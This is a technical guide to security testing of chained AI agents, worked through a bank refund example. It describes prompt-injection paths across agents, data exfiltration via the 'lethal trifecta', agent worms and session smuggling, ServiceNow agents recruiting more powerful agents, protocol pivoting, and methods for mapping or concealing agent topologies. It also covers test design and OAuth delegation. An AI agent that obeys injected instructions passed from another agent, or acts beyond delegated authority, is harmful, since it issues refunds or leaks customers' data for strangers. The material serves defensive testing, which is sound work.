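*AIHound* scans a computer for exposed keys, tokens and MCP server secrets belonging to 29 AI tools, and can export its results to BloodHound. Netwrix's *Exporting AIHound Data to BloodHound CE* includes a query that traces the path from an AI tool to an MCP server, then to the credential the server requires and the service that credential opens. Another query starts from the most critical credentials and lists everything within four steps. For the bank, the first query might reveal the mail server's key to the case archive.

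SpecterOps has extended the commercial version of BloodHound to agents in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing identities. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* gives the example of a public agent that lets anonymous users reach functions that run under a logged-in identity. SpecterOps also warns that several agent identities can depend on one blueprint, so an attacker who takes over the blueprint may gain access to all of them. The same graph can include accounts from Amazon's cloud, GitHub and Okta (SpecterOps, 2026), so a path can start at an agent and end in a system unrelated to AI.

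The open-source project *agent-bom* draws a graph of selected agents and the MCP servers, tools and software packages they share. Two agents that never exchange a message may still use the same database or credential through a shared server. A search that only followed calls between agents would miss that connection.

These tools work mainly from local files, permissions and other records that an owner can supply. They can describe the bank's side in detail, but B would probably appear only as an address, with nothing shown behind it. The tester would have to add C from other evidence.

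An attack along a path in the graph may still fail. For example, B might have permission to approve refunds but ask an employee to confirm each one.

### What configuration files show

For a tester with access to configuration files, reading them is the easiest way to find agents behind other agents, because it doesn't require running any agent. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined the configuration of AI coding agents in 3,171 public GitHub repositories. They call this layer the harness, and it includes instructions, permissions, MCP servers and definitions of subagents to which the main agent can delegate work.

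Of these repositories, 2,660 were assembled setups and 511 were collections of reusable skills. Among the setups, 1,063 had MCP configuration and 773 defined subagents. A tester could therefore find many declared connections without querying any agents. The median setup had six components, but the largest had 500, so finding these connections can still require an automatic scanner.

The researchers' scanner looked for settings that could create a security risk:

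| Setting | Setups | Share of 2,660 |
|---|---|---|
| MCP package without a fixed version | 260 | 9.8% |
| Skill that approves a broad range of tools in advance | 101 | 3.8% |
| Broad permission to execute commands | 67 | 2.5% |
| At least one of the three | 409 | 15.4% |

Of the setups with MCP configuration, 24.5% had a package without a fixed version. This figure applies only to the repositories studied. The researchers searched places where developers advertise agent software and removed repositories with few components, so the figure may be quite different for private company systems.

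A map based only on the files would include agents that the program never loads. In 22 setups, a subagent was defined without the required description, and Claude Code skips a named subagent that lacks one, according to its documentation.

The study's own correction is an even better example. The scanner treated permission to use the file-search command `find` as permission to run any program, because `find` can start other programs. But Claude Code does not automatically approve that use of the command. The researchers had checked the scanner with a second program they built, but the two programs' agreement proved little because both relied on the same assumption. They removed 62 findings after reading the documentation.

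One author also reviewed the findings by hand and agreed with the study's earlier labels in 93.3% of cases. Agreement fell to 70.7% among the harder cases, which a language model had labelled. Cohen's kappa for those cases was only 0.23, so much of the agreement could be due to chance.

Kapner and colleagues did not measure recall or what happened when the agents ran. They separate three claims that are easy to confuse: that a declaration exists, that the client software gives it a certain meaning, and that an installation uses it. A configuration file shows that the declaration exists. The tester needs the software's documentation to establish what it means and a log or test to establish that an installation uses it, so the tester should initially label an edge found in a file "declared".

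### Inferring the structure from outside

Researchers have also tried to reconstruct systems of agents without access to their configuration. They call the pattern of connections between agents the topology. Most of this work presents the problem as theft of a company's design, but the same methods show what an outside tester might learn.

#### Getting each agent to disclose itself

*IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack called MASLEAK. The attacker can send queries to the first agent and read the last agent's output, but cannot see the messages in between. Somewhat like a computer worm, the query spreads from agent to agent. Each agent copies it into its output along with its own name and details, so the information accumulates as it moves through the system.

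The software first assumes that the agents form a line in the order their names appear. It then corrects this assumption using what each agent discloses about where its input came from. Several queries with different wording help remove invented details.

The main test used 810 artificial systems for software, finance and medicine, each with three to six agents. The researchers also tested ten applications built with CrewAI and ten on Coze, two platforms for building such systems. In the table, 1 is a perfect score:

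| Systems tested | Number of agents (F1) | Similarity of structure | Tools identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, GPT-4o-mini | 0.944 | 0.868 | 0.352 |
| Artificial, GPT-4o | 0.986 | 0.904 | 0.567 |
| Artificial, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.989 | 0.890 | 0.711 |
| Artificial, Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.988 | 0.887 | 0.442 |
| Ten CrewAI applications | 0.957 | 0.943 | 0.538 |
| Ten Coze applications | 0.991 | 0.975 | 0.593 |

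The attack typically needed fewer than ten queries. It was much better at finding agents than at finding their tools, which limits its use for security testing because the tools determine what damage an agent can do. When the attack did extract tool information, at least 93% of it was correct, so most of the low scores came from missing answers. But the software matched each answer to the closest entry in a list of known tools, and a tester facing an unfamiliar company would not have that list.

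The researchers ran published CrewAI applications on their own computers and recruited doctoral students to design the Coze ones. This was a responsible choice, but it means no company was operating or defending the applications, which the paper describes as real-world systems. Results also varied, with an average score across all measures of only 0.227 on a CrewAI screenplay writer.

Wang and colleagues express the chance of success as the product of three probabilities: that the query reaches an agent, that the agent discloses the information, and that the information appears in the final output. The same reasoning applies to ordinary relayed probing. If each probability were 80%, the tester would get an answer only about half the time.

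Their systems were also easier to map than the bank's chain in one respect, because each agent passed its output forward and the attacker read what the last one produced. In the bank example, B returns its result to A, which then writes to the customer. A detail about C would reach the customer only if B included it in that result and A kept it when rewriting.

#### Inferring connections from the messages

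A simple filter that removes agents' identifiers from messages can stop MASLEAK from mapping a system. When Xiong and colleagues applied one, the attack's accuracy fell almost to zero. Their own method, WebWeaver, uses the content of the messages instead of the identifiers.

WebWeaver starts from one agent that the attacker controls. It predicts which agent wrote each incoming message, then tries to get neighbouring agents to forward their message histories and pass the same request on. This method reconstructed the connections between agents with F1 scores from 0.87 to 1.00. If the neighbours refuse, a second method estimates the remaining connections from the known ones and from examples of other systems. It scored from 0.79 to 0.82.

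The bank is in a similar position because it controls A. But WebWeaver assumes the attacker already knows which agents take part, and the bank may not know that C exists. WebWeaver also treats connections as undirected, so the result would not show whether B calls C or C calls B.

*CIA* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a third attack. According to *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker first gets the system to include its agents' intermediate reasoning in the final answer. Software then compares these texts, because two agents are more likely to be directly connected if their outputs are closely related in meaning.

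In *Illusion*, Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this attack and measured an F1 score of over 0.87 for individual connections. That is its best-case performance, and it assumes that the attacker already has the messages between agents. When they gave the messages to GPT-5.4 and asked it to infer the structure, it scored just over 0.62 for individual connections but over 0.82 for the similarity of the whole graph. Similarity can therefore be high even when many connections are wrong, so readers of these papers need both measures.

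A connection inferred this way is less certain than one an agent reported, because similar texts may only mean that two agents worked on the same question. Testers should treat it as a lead and keep it out of the graph until they have other evidence.

#### Defences against mapping

Wang and colleagues tested several general defences against prompt injection. One marked user text as data, another repeated the original task after the user text, and a third warned the agent about malicious instructions. These three reduced the recovery of exact system prompts from 0.623 to below 0.5, but the paper does not report how they affected the reconstructed structure. In a separate test, instructions to refuse reduced structural similarity only from 0.902 to 0.801.

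Two methods for detecting the attack did worse. One checked whether an agent could still follow a known instruction. It missed 81.8% of attacks and raised false alarms on 9.1% of harmless cases. The other looked for unusual text and missed 72.1%, with false alarms on 0.9%.

Newer defences mislead the attacker. MIRAGE, which He and colleagues propose, leaves the real connections in place but rewrites the reasoning that outsiders can see so that it fits a false structure. They measured the attacks' success by AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a real connection above a false one, where 0.5 means guessing. Attacks had an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68 against MIRAGE, which is still better than guessing, compared with 0.70 to 0.81 against two simpler defences.

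MIRAGE cannot help if the original messages leak. Illusion therefore adds real messages between agents that have no need to communicate. It reduced the F1 score of Wu and colleagues' attack from over 0.87 to 0.62. For GPT-5.4, the score fell from over 0.62 to below 0.38. In all 18 combinations of model, structure and task set, the extra messages changed the system's answers by no more than the limit Cheung and colleagues had set in advance.

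These defences can mislead honest testers. If the processor used one, a tester could report a connection that exists only to deceive, or one that carries traffic but has no part in the work. Observing a message would not prove that the connection is used for the work, because Illusion actually sends its false messages. The tester would have to ask the processor what the connection is for.

### How a map ages

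A correct map can become wrong even if the bank's own files don't change. If a configuration names an MCP package without a version, a later installation may fetch different software, which could have new tools or send data to another service. Kapner and colleagues found packages named without a version in nearly a quarter of the setups with MCP configuration that they studied. Fixing the version prevents this for the package itself, but the other packages it depends on may also need fixed versions.

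B's operator can also replace C with another fraud firm while B's address and card stay the same. Some systems choose connections automatically for a particular kind of task. A dispute about a hotel bill might follow a different path from one about a stolen card, so a map based on the first would be incomplete for the second. He et al. tested MIRAGE on three programs that design systems this way.

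A long search may combine connections that existed at different times. The tester could examine A in the morning and C the next day, after B has stopped using C. The date on each edge shows this. Before relying on a path, the tester should recheck every connection in it, starting with any known only from an agent's report.

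## Attacks that appear only across several hops

A map of connections shows where an attack could travel, but a tester has to run the whole chain to find out whether it does.

A chain-level flaw is a violation of a security rule that occurs only when components work together, even though each component passes its own tests. In the example of the stranger's letter to the bank, agents A and B each pass their own test but can together break the rule that no stranger can cause a refund.

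This definition excludes many flaws that an attacker might reach through a chain. If B's case database accepted any password, a test of the database alone would reveal the flaw. The difference matters for repairs because the database has one owner who can fix it, whereas with the refund, the bank and the processor can each produce a clean test report and expect the other to change something.

### Protocols that are weaker in combination

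*AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) looked for such flaws in the protocols' design. It used simplified models of MCP, A2A and three other agent protocols, written in TLA+, a language for describing the states a system can enter. A program then explored every state of each model and reported any that broke a security rule.

To study combinations of protocols, they connected protocol models through a bridge, a component that carries results from one protocol into another. Agent A acts as a bridge when it puts a result from an MCP tool into an A2A message. One rule required that a weakness on one side of the bridge not give anyone extra permissions on the other. Another required that at least one side record the bridge's actions.

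The five combined models had 21 such rules between them, and 20 failed. All five rules failed in the model of chained tool servers, where one MCP server passes calls to another.

Even without malicious text, a sensitive action that requires the user's consent in one protocol can skip that step if the bridge sends it through a protocol that doesn't require consent. For example, a refund tool on the bank's own MCP server might require an employee to confirm each payment, while a refund that A requests from B in an A2A message goes through without confirmation.

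Zheng and Zhang point out that checking the protocols one at a time would reveal none of the 20 failures. This is partly true by definition, because the rules concern a bridge and a model of a single protocol has no bridge. The models are small, with two or three agents and two capabilities. A failure in one is still a real failure of the design as modelled, but it shows only what the protocols permit, not how often a real language model would follow the injected text. Zheng and Zhang have so far withheld the step-by-step traces and the tests on running software to give the affected developers time to respond.

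### Tools that are dangerous together

The best-known dangerous combination of tools is one that brings in text from strangers, one that reads private data, and one that can send data out. The programmer Simon Willison named it the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. If an agent has all three, a stranger can write an instruction that gets the agent to collect private data and send it out.

In the bank example, the three parts belong to different agents:

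| Tool | Agent that uses it | Text from strangers | Private data | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader for letters and chat messages | A | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| `send_customer_mail` | A | No | No | Yes |
| Case lookup | B | Yes | Yes | No |

A stranger could write to ask for the details of another customer's dispute. Agent A passes the request to agent B, B looks up the case and returns it, and A mails the answer. Each tool works as its developer intended. Reviewing each agent separately could miss the attack, because A alone might expose little private data and B alone cannot send mail. Dividing tools between agents therefore gives no protection if the agents pass results to each other.

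The case lookup has two entries because a case file contains whatever the customer wrote in it. Tools that read private records often also bring in text written by strangers, which a tester can easily overlook.

It is also easy to miss the ways data can leave the system. A tool that fetches web pages can send data out by including it in the URL it requests. A search tool can send data to its own operator. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that a tool's arguments can be manipulated so that requests to an outside server include unintended data, such as the conversation history. The agent would seem to be making an ordinary tool call.

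Testing every combination of tools by hand quickly becomes impractical, because a chain with 40 tools has 9,880 possible sets of three. If the tester first labels each tool and finds five that bring in strangers' text, eight that read private data and three that send data out, only 5 × 8 × 3 = 120 sets remain, or fewer if some tools have two labels. The capability graph reduces the number further, because a set matters only if data can pass from each tool to the next.

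Agent Cards can hide the same problem. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe skill chaining, which works because a host agent tends to judge each skill separately.

Removing any one of the three parts stops this kind of theft, but it may also stop useful work. For example, when Maloyan and Namiot blocked all transfers between servers, their agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. The bank could make a narrower change by having the mail tool send case details only to the address on file for that customer, so that a stranger could no longer choose the recipient.

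But that change would not prevent the refund. An attacker who wants to alter something rather than steal data needs only a way to get text in and a tool that can alter it.

### How an instruction passes from one agent to another

When agent A forwards a dispute, it usually writes a new message in ordinary language, which may quote the letter, summarize it or include its text as part of A's own request. The message B receives may not mark which sentences came from the bank and which came from the stranger who wrote the letter. B's login check establishes that A sent the message, but not who wrote each part of it.

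Filtering the text at each hop is a weak defence. Zheng and Zhang cite a rule in the MCP specification that servers must sanitise the output of their tools, but they found that the reference development kit does no sanitising. Developers would also have difficulty following the rule. A program can remove dangerous characters from a database query, but a request for a refund contains none, and a dispute agent receives such requests all day.

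An instruction can also pass between agents that never call each other. *Agent-to-Agent Worm Propagation in MCP-Based AI Systems*, a poster by Yildirim and Kultekin presented at the DEF CON 34 security conference, describes an attack in which one agent reads a poisoned tool description and writes text into a shared channel, such as a Slack conversation or a GitHub issue. Later, a second agent reads the channel as part of its normal work and may carry out the instruction with its own tools and permissions. The capability graph therefore needs an edge from each agent to every shared place where it can write, and an edge from each of those places to every agent that reads it.

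Instructions can also travel back towards the user. In October 2025, Unit 42 described agent session smuggling, in which a malicious remote agent uses an ongoing conversation to slip extra instructions to the agent that called it. The attack depends on both agents remembering earlier messages, as A2A agents can. If B were malicious, it could respond to a dispute from A with a series of reasonable questions about the payment, then ask A to look up something unrelated. Each message would arrive in a task that A had opened. The customer would see only A's final answer, so a tester has to record the messages between the agents.

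Session smuggling requires a dishonest or compromised partner, whereas anyone could mail the refund letter. A bank that chooses its partners carefully has less reason to worry about this attack, but an intruder could still take over an honest partner's agent.

### Agents that recruit each other in ServiceNow

A commercial example of a chain-level flaw comes from ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to handle support requests and internal records. Its AI product, Now Assist, lets agents discover one another and work together. The security company AppOmni (2025) reported that an attacker could use agent discovery to carry out unauthorised actions, even when ServiceNow's protection features were on.

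AppOmni calls the attack second-order prompt injection. An agent with a harmless job reads the attacker's text during ordinary work and recruits a more powerful agent to carry out its instructions, so the attacker does not need to reach the powerful agent directly. According to The Hacker News (2025), an attacker could copy and remove company data, change records and gain higher privileges.

This was possible partly because Now Assist grouped agents into the same team by default, which let them find each other without anyone choosing to allow it. AppOmni also blames the choice of an insecure language model. Aaron Costello, AppOmni's head of SaaS research, told The Hacker News that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" and resulted from the configuration.

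TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports that ServiceNow considered the system to be working as intended and did not change it, but described the risks more clearly in its documentation. The researcher agreed that every part worked as designed, but drew a different conclusion. Each customer therefore has to find out for itself whether its combination of agents is safe.

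AppOmni recommends having a person supervise powerful agents, disabling settings that let agents act without approval, and separating agents with different duties. Separation removes the connection between the agents, while supervision leaves it in place and relies on an employee to notice a strange request. That gets harder when the employee approves hundreds of requests a day. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents. Its findings don't include a success rate, so a bank cannot tell from them how often the attack would work.

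### The dispute over protocol pivoting

In October 2026, news articles described attacks that Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, had demonstrated on systems connected with organisations including Google, JPMorgan Chase, the security company Rapid7, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital service and the US federal government.

The Russian article *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* explains the common pattern. One agent reads a malicious instruction and passes it to the next agent as an ordinary task. The second agent trusts the first, so it carries out an instruction it might have refused from an outsider. Some of these attacks ended in server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send requests to internal addresses that outsiders cannot reach. The French article *Le Model Context Protocol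 (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* adds that MCP servers hold agents' credentials and that agents trust other internal agents by default.

Mohiuddin calls this class of attack protocol pivoting. The preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) defines it as an attack that enters through one protocol and exploits the trust between protocols to reach capabilities available only through another. The preprint's scenarios include moving from an MCP tool to an A2A agent with more privileges, and impersonating an A2A agent to add capabilities on the MCP side. Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec disputes that this is new and considers it a form of prompt injection.

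The flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases helps to assess the disagreement. The toolbox could follow a redirect from one web address to another without properly checking whether the new address was internal. OSV's public record, *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), rates the flaw 8.0 out of 10 and lists versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 as affected. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* notes that an attacker or a malicious prompt could supply the input that triggers it.

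A tester with only the toolbox could therefore have found this flaw by checking whether the toolbox follows a redirect to an internal address. Google fixed the flaw in the toolbox by restricting which addresses the toolbox may contact. By the definition used here, this is an ordinary flaw in one component, and the chain of agents only gave an attacker another way to reach it.

Vervier seems to be right about how the attacks work, because they rely on prompt injection whichever protocol carries the text. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), an Internet-Draft apparently by Mohiuddin himself, also describes the flaws in MCP servers as recurring classes of vulnerability. Still, "protocol pivoting" describes a path that testers often miss, because the person who tests a company's MCP servers may never look at its A2A traffic.

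Severity scores may not reflect it either. Rapid7's flaw, which the company fixed in September, scored only 2.7 out of 10. The score for Google's flaw includes serious effects on the toolbox but none on other systems, even though attackers use SSRF to reach other systems. A tester should therefore not ignore a low-scoring flaw if the graph shows that strangers' text can reach it and that an attacker could reach valuable systems through it.

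### Testing a whole chain

To test for a chain-level flaw, the tester plants something harmless at the start of the chain and checks what happens at the end. For the bank's refund rule, the test could go like this:

1. The tester writes down the rule and chooses a harmless action to stand in for the refund, such as adding a particular label to an invented case.
2. The tester prepares a letter that contains a marker, a random reference number that appears nowhere else, together with a request for the label.
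3. The letter enters through the same channel a stranger would use, and A starts its normal task.
4. The tester records whether the marker appears in A's message to B, in B's message to C and in any tool call.
5. The tester opens the case record itself and checks for the label.
6. The tester removes the label, closes the case and repeats the test with a new marker.

The result on its own would not show that the flaw belongs to the chain. For that, the tester needs to compare several conditions:

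| Condition | Result expected if the flaw is chain-level |
|---|---|
| Letter sent to A, with B replaced by a program that only records messages | A forwards the text but changes no case |
| Same request sent to B from an outsider's account | B refuses |
| Ordinary letter sent through the whole chain | No label appears |
| Letter with the marker and request sent through the whole chain | The label appears |

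If B also obeyed the outsider, B would have an ordinary flaw that the processor could fix without involving the bank. If the label appeared after a normal letter, the tester would have chosen a poor stand-in, perhaps a label that B adds to every new case.

#### Why the text is a poor measure of success

A test program can easily search A's reply for the marker, but finding it proves only that the text reached A. The agent might repeat the marker while explaining that it ignored a suspicious request. It might also claim to have added a label that does not exist.

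The opposite error, concluding that the attack stopped at A when it did not, is more dangerous. It can happen when A's reply contains a polite refusal although its message has already reached B. It can also happen when A rewords the request and leaves out the reference number, although the label appears in the case.

The tester should therefore count a success only when the final action happens, and use the marker to find where failed attempts stopped. Manually reading the messages at each hop in at least some runs shows how often an instruction is passed on without its marker.

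When a test's final action stands in for another action, the result needs careful interpretation. For example, B may be able to add a label without approval but need an employee's approval to issue a refund. Adding the label then shows that B followed a stranger's instruction, but a separate test is needed to show whether a refund would get past the approval.

#### Observing each hop

Records from one protocol cover only part of the path. The mail server's log contains MCP calls and B's log contains A2A messages, but A decides what to copy from one to the other. Zheng and Zhang found that none of the protocols they studied sets security requirements for this bridging step, and that neither side records it. In the bank example, the tester would need the log of A's host program, including the text that A's model received and wrote.

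A test can also miss a successful attack by ending too soon. In Yildirim and Kultekin's model, the second agent acts only when it next reads the shared channel, which may be long after the first agent has finished. A test that ended with the first agent's reply would record the attack as a failure. The tester should decide in advance on an observation period long enough to include any scheduled jobs, such as an agent that summarises open cases every night.

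### How many runs a chain test needs

Language models do not respond in the same way every time, so a single run says little. Suppose that A passes the instruction to B in 60% of runs. When it does, B passes it to C in 50% of cases, and when C receives it, C's tool carries out the action in 40%. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12

or 12%. In 100 runs, the tester would expect this pattern:

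| Point in the chain | Expected runs (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Letter reaches A | 100 |
| Instruction reaches B | 60 |
| Instruction reaches C | 30 |
| C's tool carries out the action | 12 |

If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* runs is 0.88ⁿ. For ten runs this is about 28%, so more than a quarter of testers who stopped there would report that the chain was safe. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the tester needs the smallest *n* for which 0.88ⁿ is no more than 0.05:

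n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.88 ≈ 23.4

which means 24 runs.

An attacker can also repeat the attempt. Someone who sent 50 letters would have a better than 99% chance that at least one worked, unless the bank noticed the earlier ones. A public chat window may therefore be at risk even if the end-to-end success rate in a test report looks low.

#### What a test without successes establishes

A tester does not know an attack's success rate in advance and may see no successes at all. If ten runs all fail, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 24 failures the upper limit is about 12%, and after 100 it is about 3%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the tester would need 299 runs without a success. A report of "no successful attacks" should therefore include the number of runs and this upper limit.

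The records from each hop help when attacks rarely succeed. If none of ten runs ended in the final action but the instruction reached C in three of them, the bank knows that only C prevented the action in those three. If the instruction never left A, the bank has some evidence that A stops it, though ten runs is a small sample.

#### Testing the hops separately

The tester can save time by testing each hop separately. With the rates above, four runs would give a 95% chance of seeing the instruction pass from A to B, with five needed for B to C and six for C's tool. That is 15 short tests instead of 24 runs of the whole chain.

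However, the tester has to supply the input for the later hops, and it may differ from what B would write. For example, C may refuse the original sentence from the letter but accept B's politer summary of it. Saved messages from runs of the whole chain make better inputs. Even then, multiplying the separate rates gives only an estimate, which the tester should check with some complete runs.

#### Checking a repair

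If the processor changes C so that it carries out the action in 20% of cases instead of 40%, the end-to-end rate falls from 12% to 6%. The tester would need roughly 360 runs before the change and 360 after to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test. Testing C alone with saved messages would need only about 80 runs before and 80 after, because the difference between 40% and 20% is much larger.

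A fix is easier to verify if it does not depend on a model's judgement. If B's software refused every refund without a signed approval from a bank employee, the tester could read the code and try a few requests that should fail, and would learn little more from hundreds of runs.

### What existing benchmarks leave untested

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for agents that use MCP tools. It has 2,000 attack cases, based on 405 tools and 65 realistic tasks in ten subject areas. It actually runs the tools, whereas some earlier benchmarks only simulated their output.

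The attacker controls one MCP server and can plant text in outside data, but cannot change the user's request. The 12 attack types cover three stages of an agent's work:

- While the agent plans, the attacker tries to influence its choice of tool, with a name that resembles a trusted tool's, an exaggerated description or an instruction in the description.
- When the agent calls a tool, the tool asks for information it has no need of, such as the name of the agent's language model.
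- When the agent reads the result, the text may pretend to come from the user, report a false error with instructions for fixing it, or include a malicious instruction from a document.

Some of the types combine attacks from different stages.

One attack, tool transfer, is close to a multi-hop chain. The first tool does nothing harmful itself but tells the agent that another tool has replaced it. The agent then calls the second tool, which carries out the attack. A reviewer who tested the first tool alone would find only a misleading message.

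The highest attack success rate was 75.83%. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models, according to the abstract, though one passage of the paper gives nine. They found that better-performing models were more vulnerable because they are better at calling tools and following instructions. The benchmark therefore also reports a combined score for security and usefulness, so an agent cannot do well by refusing every task. The paper is from 2025, so its figures may not hold for current models.

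MCP Security Bench tests the interaction between one agent and its tools. In the bank example, it could be adapted to test A with its mail server and, separately, B with its case database. These tests would not cover the messages from A to B or from B to C, so they could not detect the refund flaw. A tester also cannot estimate the risk of the chain by multiplying two of the benchmark's attack success rates, because B would receive a message from a trusted partner rather than a suspicious tool result.

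A2ASecBench, a benchmark by another group of researchers, starts from A2A. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues say it covers the whole course of an A2A exchange, with six classes of attack. Two of these use Agent Cards, either to imitate another agent's card or to conceal what an agent can do. Both take effect when the host decides which agents to admit, so they test the host's choice of B before any task begins. A host could pass these tests by choosing the genuine B and still forward the stranger's letter to it. The two attacks also don't test what B's tools and agent C do afterwards.

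A bank could use both benchmarks to look for weak components before testing the chain. The published results cannot replace a test of the bank's own combination, because the refund flaw depends on how its specific A writes to its specific B.

### Programs that see only the conversation

General attack-testing programs have a similar gap. PyRIT, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, sends prompts to a target, adapts them over several turns and scores the replies. This works well when the harm is in the text, such as dangerous advice from a chatbot. If PyRIT were connected to the bank's chat window, it would have access to A's replies, but not to A's message to B, B's request to C or the change to the case record.

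Testers can extend PyRIT with new targets and scoring methods written in Python. One custom scoring method could open the test case after each run and look for the label, and another could search the bank's logs for the marker. PyRIT would then supply varied prompts, and the scoring methods would use the bank's own records to determine whether an attack had worked. They could check B's records only if the processor gave the tester access.

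## Whether authority stays within its limits

An instruction that reaches agent B or C does harm only if that agent has the authority to carry it out and no check stops it. A receiving agent therefore has to verify who sent a request, whose authority it carries, and whether that authority covers the requested act.

Suppose a customer disputes a card payment of EUR 120. She is allowed to dispute her own payment but not to approve a refund. Agent A then asks agent B to approve one. B's login check does not show whether A is acting for this customer, another customer or a bank employee, or what that person is allowed to do. If B relies on the login alone, the request gets all the permissions of A's account with the processor. Agent C has even less information, because it checks only B's login and has no contact with the customer.

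| What B has to establish | Evidence B needs | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent the request | A's login or signature | An outsider poses as A |
| Whose authority it carries | A grant for this customer that A cannot forge | A uses the bank's full authority for one customer |
| Whether the act is within that authority | A comparison between the refund and the limits in the grant | Permission to open a dispute becomes permission to approve a refund |

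An agent's final action can be authenticated but no longer connected to the original permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem. A signed Agent Card cannot restore the connection.

### Tokens that carry another party's authority

One way to pass authority along is to exchange tokens. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how a service can trade a token it has received for one that works at the next service. In the bank example, B could do this before calling C:

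1. B sends an authorization server the token that came with A's request. This is the subject token, and it identifies the customer.
2. B can add an actor token, which identifies B itself.
3. B names the service it wants to call and the permissions it needs.
4. The server applies its own policy and issues a new token.

The new token can follow one of two models. Under impersonation it identifies only the customer, so C cannot tell that B is involved. Under delegation it identifies both. An invented delegation token for C could contain these fields:

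```json
{
  "sub": "customer-4471",
  "aud": "https://agents.fraudfirm.example",
  "scope": "payments.check",
  "exp": 1796120400,
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-b",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-a" }
  }
}
```

Here `sub` is the customer, `aud` is the intended recipient, `scope` is the list of permissions and `exp` is the expiry time. The `act` field identifies the agent currently acting, and earlier agents are nested inside it.

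The authorization server may give B a narrower token than the one it submitted, but the standard does not require this. C must base its access decision on the token's main fields and on B as the current actor, while the entry for A is only for information. The two tokens have no lasting link, so if the bank cancels the customer's original token, B's new one may keep working until it expires.

Work on these rules continues. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to preserve and validate the path of a delegation, because token exchange has no common rules for doing so. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) describes a similar lack of common rules for how different kinds of token represent the acting party. Both are Internet-Drafts, so a tester first has to find out which rules, if any,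 the bank and the processor have agreed on.

Anyone who steals an ordinary token, called a bearer token, can use it. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues) describes how to bind a token to its sender's private key. With each request, the sender signs a proof containing the request method, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. A thief who has the token but not the key cannot produce this proof.

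The proof does not cover the request body, where the amount of a refund would normally be, and relies on the encrypted connection to protect the body. The specification also warns that a valid proof alone is not enough to decide access. If a stranger's letter has manipulated A, A will sign the resulting request with its own key, and the proof will be valid.

### The rule of attenuation

Let *S*ᵢ be the set of actions that a request has authority for at hop *i*. Attenuation requires that, at every hop,

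*S*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *S*ᵢ

This means every action permitted at the next hop was already permitted at the current one. If the rule holds at each hop, the authority at the end of the chain is a subset of what the customer granted. Limits on amounts work the same way, since refunds up to EUR 120 are a subset of refunds up to EUR 9,000.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives a more detailed version. An authority consists of permitted resources *R*, permitted actions *A*, permitted classes of data *D* and forbidden combinations of actions *X*. When an agent delegates, the software combines its authority with the role of the agent receiving the task:

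*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

A permission remains valid only if both sides have it, while prohibitions from either side continue to apply. If the bank forbids anyone who has read a case file from then sending mail outside the bank, B cannot remove that ban for C.

The rule is harder to apply when two companies define permissions differently. The processor's hypothetical agent card offers `disputes.write`, which covers both opening and updating disputes. If the bank gave the customer permission only to open a dispute, even the processor's narrowest permission would be too broad. Authority would grow at that hop even though neither company had misconfigured anything.

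Attenuation also does not limit total spending, because it applies to each token separately. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) discusses the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), a proposal in which tokens carry a spending ceiling that can only fall along the chain. If B gave two agents a token each with a ceiling of EUR 120, both tokens would comply with the rule, but the agents could together spend EUR 240, so something outside the tokens has to keep a running balance.

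*InterSAGE* (2026) explains that AIP builds attenuation into the credential. Other designs depend on a check when the request arrives. A tester should not assume that a chain has either safeguard. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes attenuation at each hop as an idea that a few early proposals share, not a settled consensus.

### Five tests of delegated authority

The tester starts with a valid request about an invented dispute and confirms that B accepts it. The tester then changes one thing at a time and checks both B's reply and the case record.

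| Test | Change in the bank example | Expected result | Why a pass can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widened authority | A grant to open disputes also permits refunds | B refuses the refund | B may have rejected a broken signature without comparing permissions |
| Changed recipient | The tester presents B's grant to C | C refuses | C may have refused only because it did not know the sender |
| Inserted hop | An extra agent passes the request from A to B | B refuses unless the bank has approved that agent | B may know the bank's usual path but have no rule for new ones |
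| Replayed request | The tester sends an accepted request again | B takes no second action | Another copy of B's server might accept it |
| Expired grant | The tester waits until the grant has expired | B refuses | A token that B obtained earlier may still work at C |

The test for widened authority needs the most preparation. Editing a signed token invalidates its signature, so if B refuses the edited token, that shows only that B checks signatures. Testing attenuation requires the bank's authorization server to sign a grant that is too broad, using a test account.

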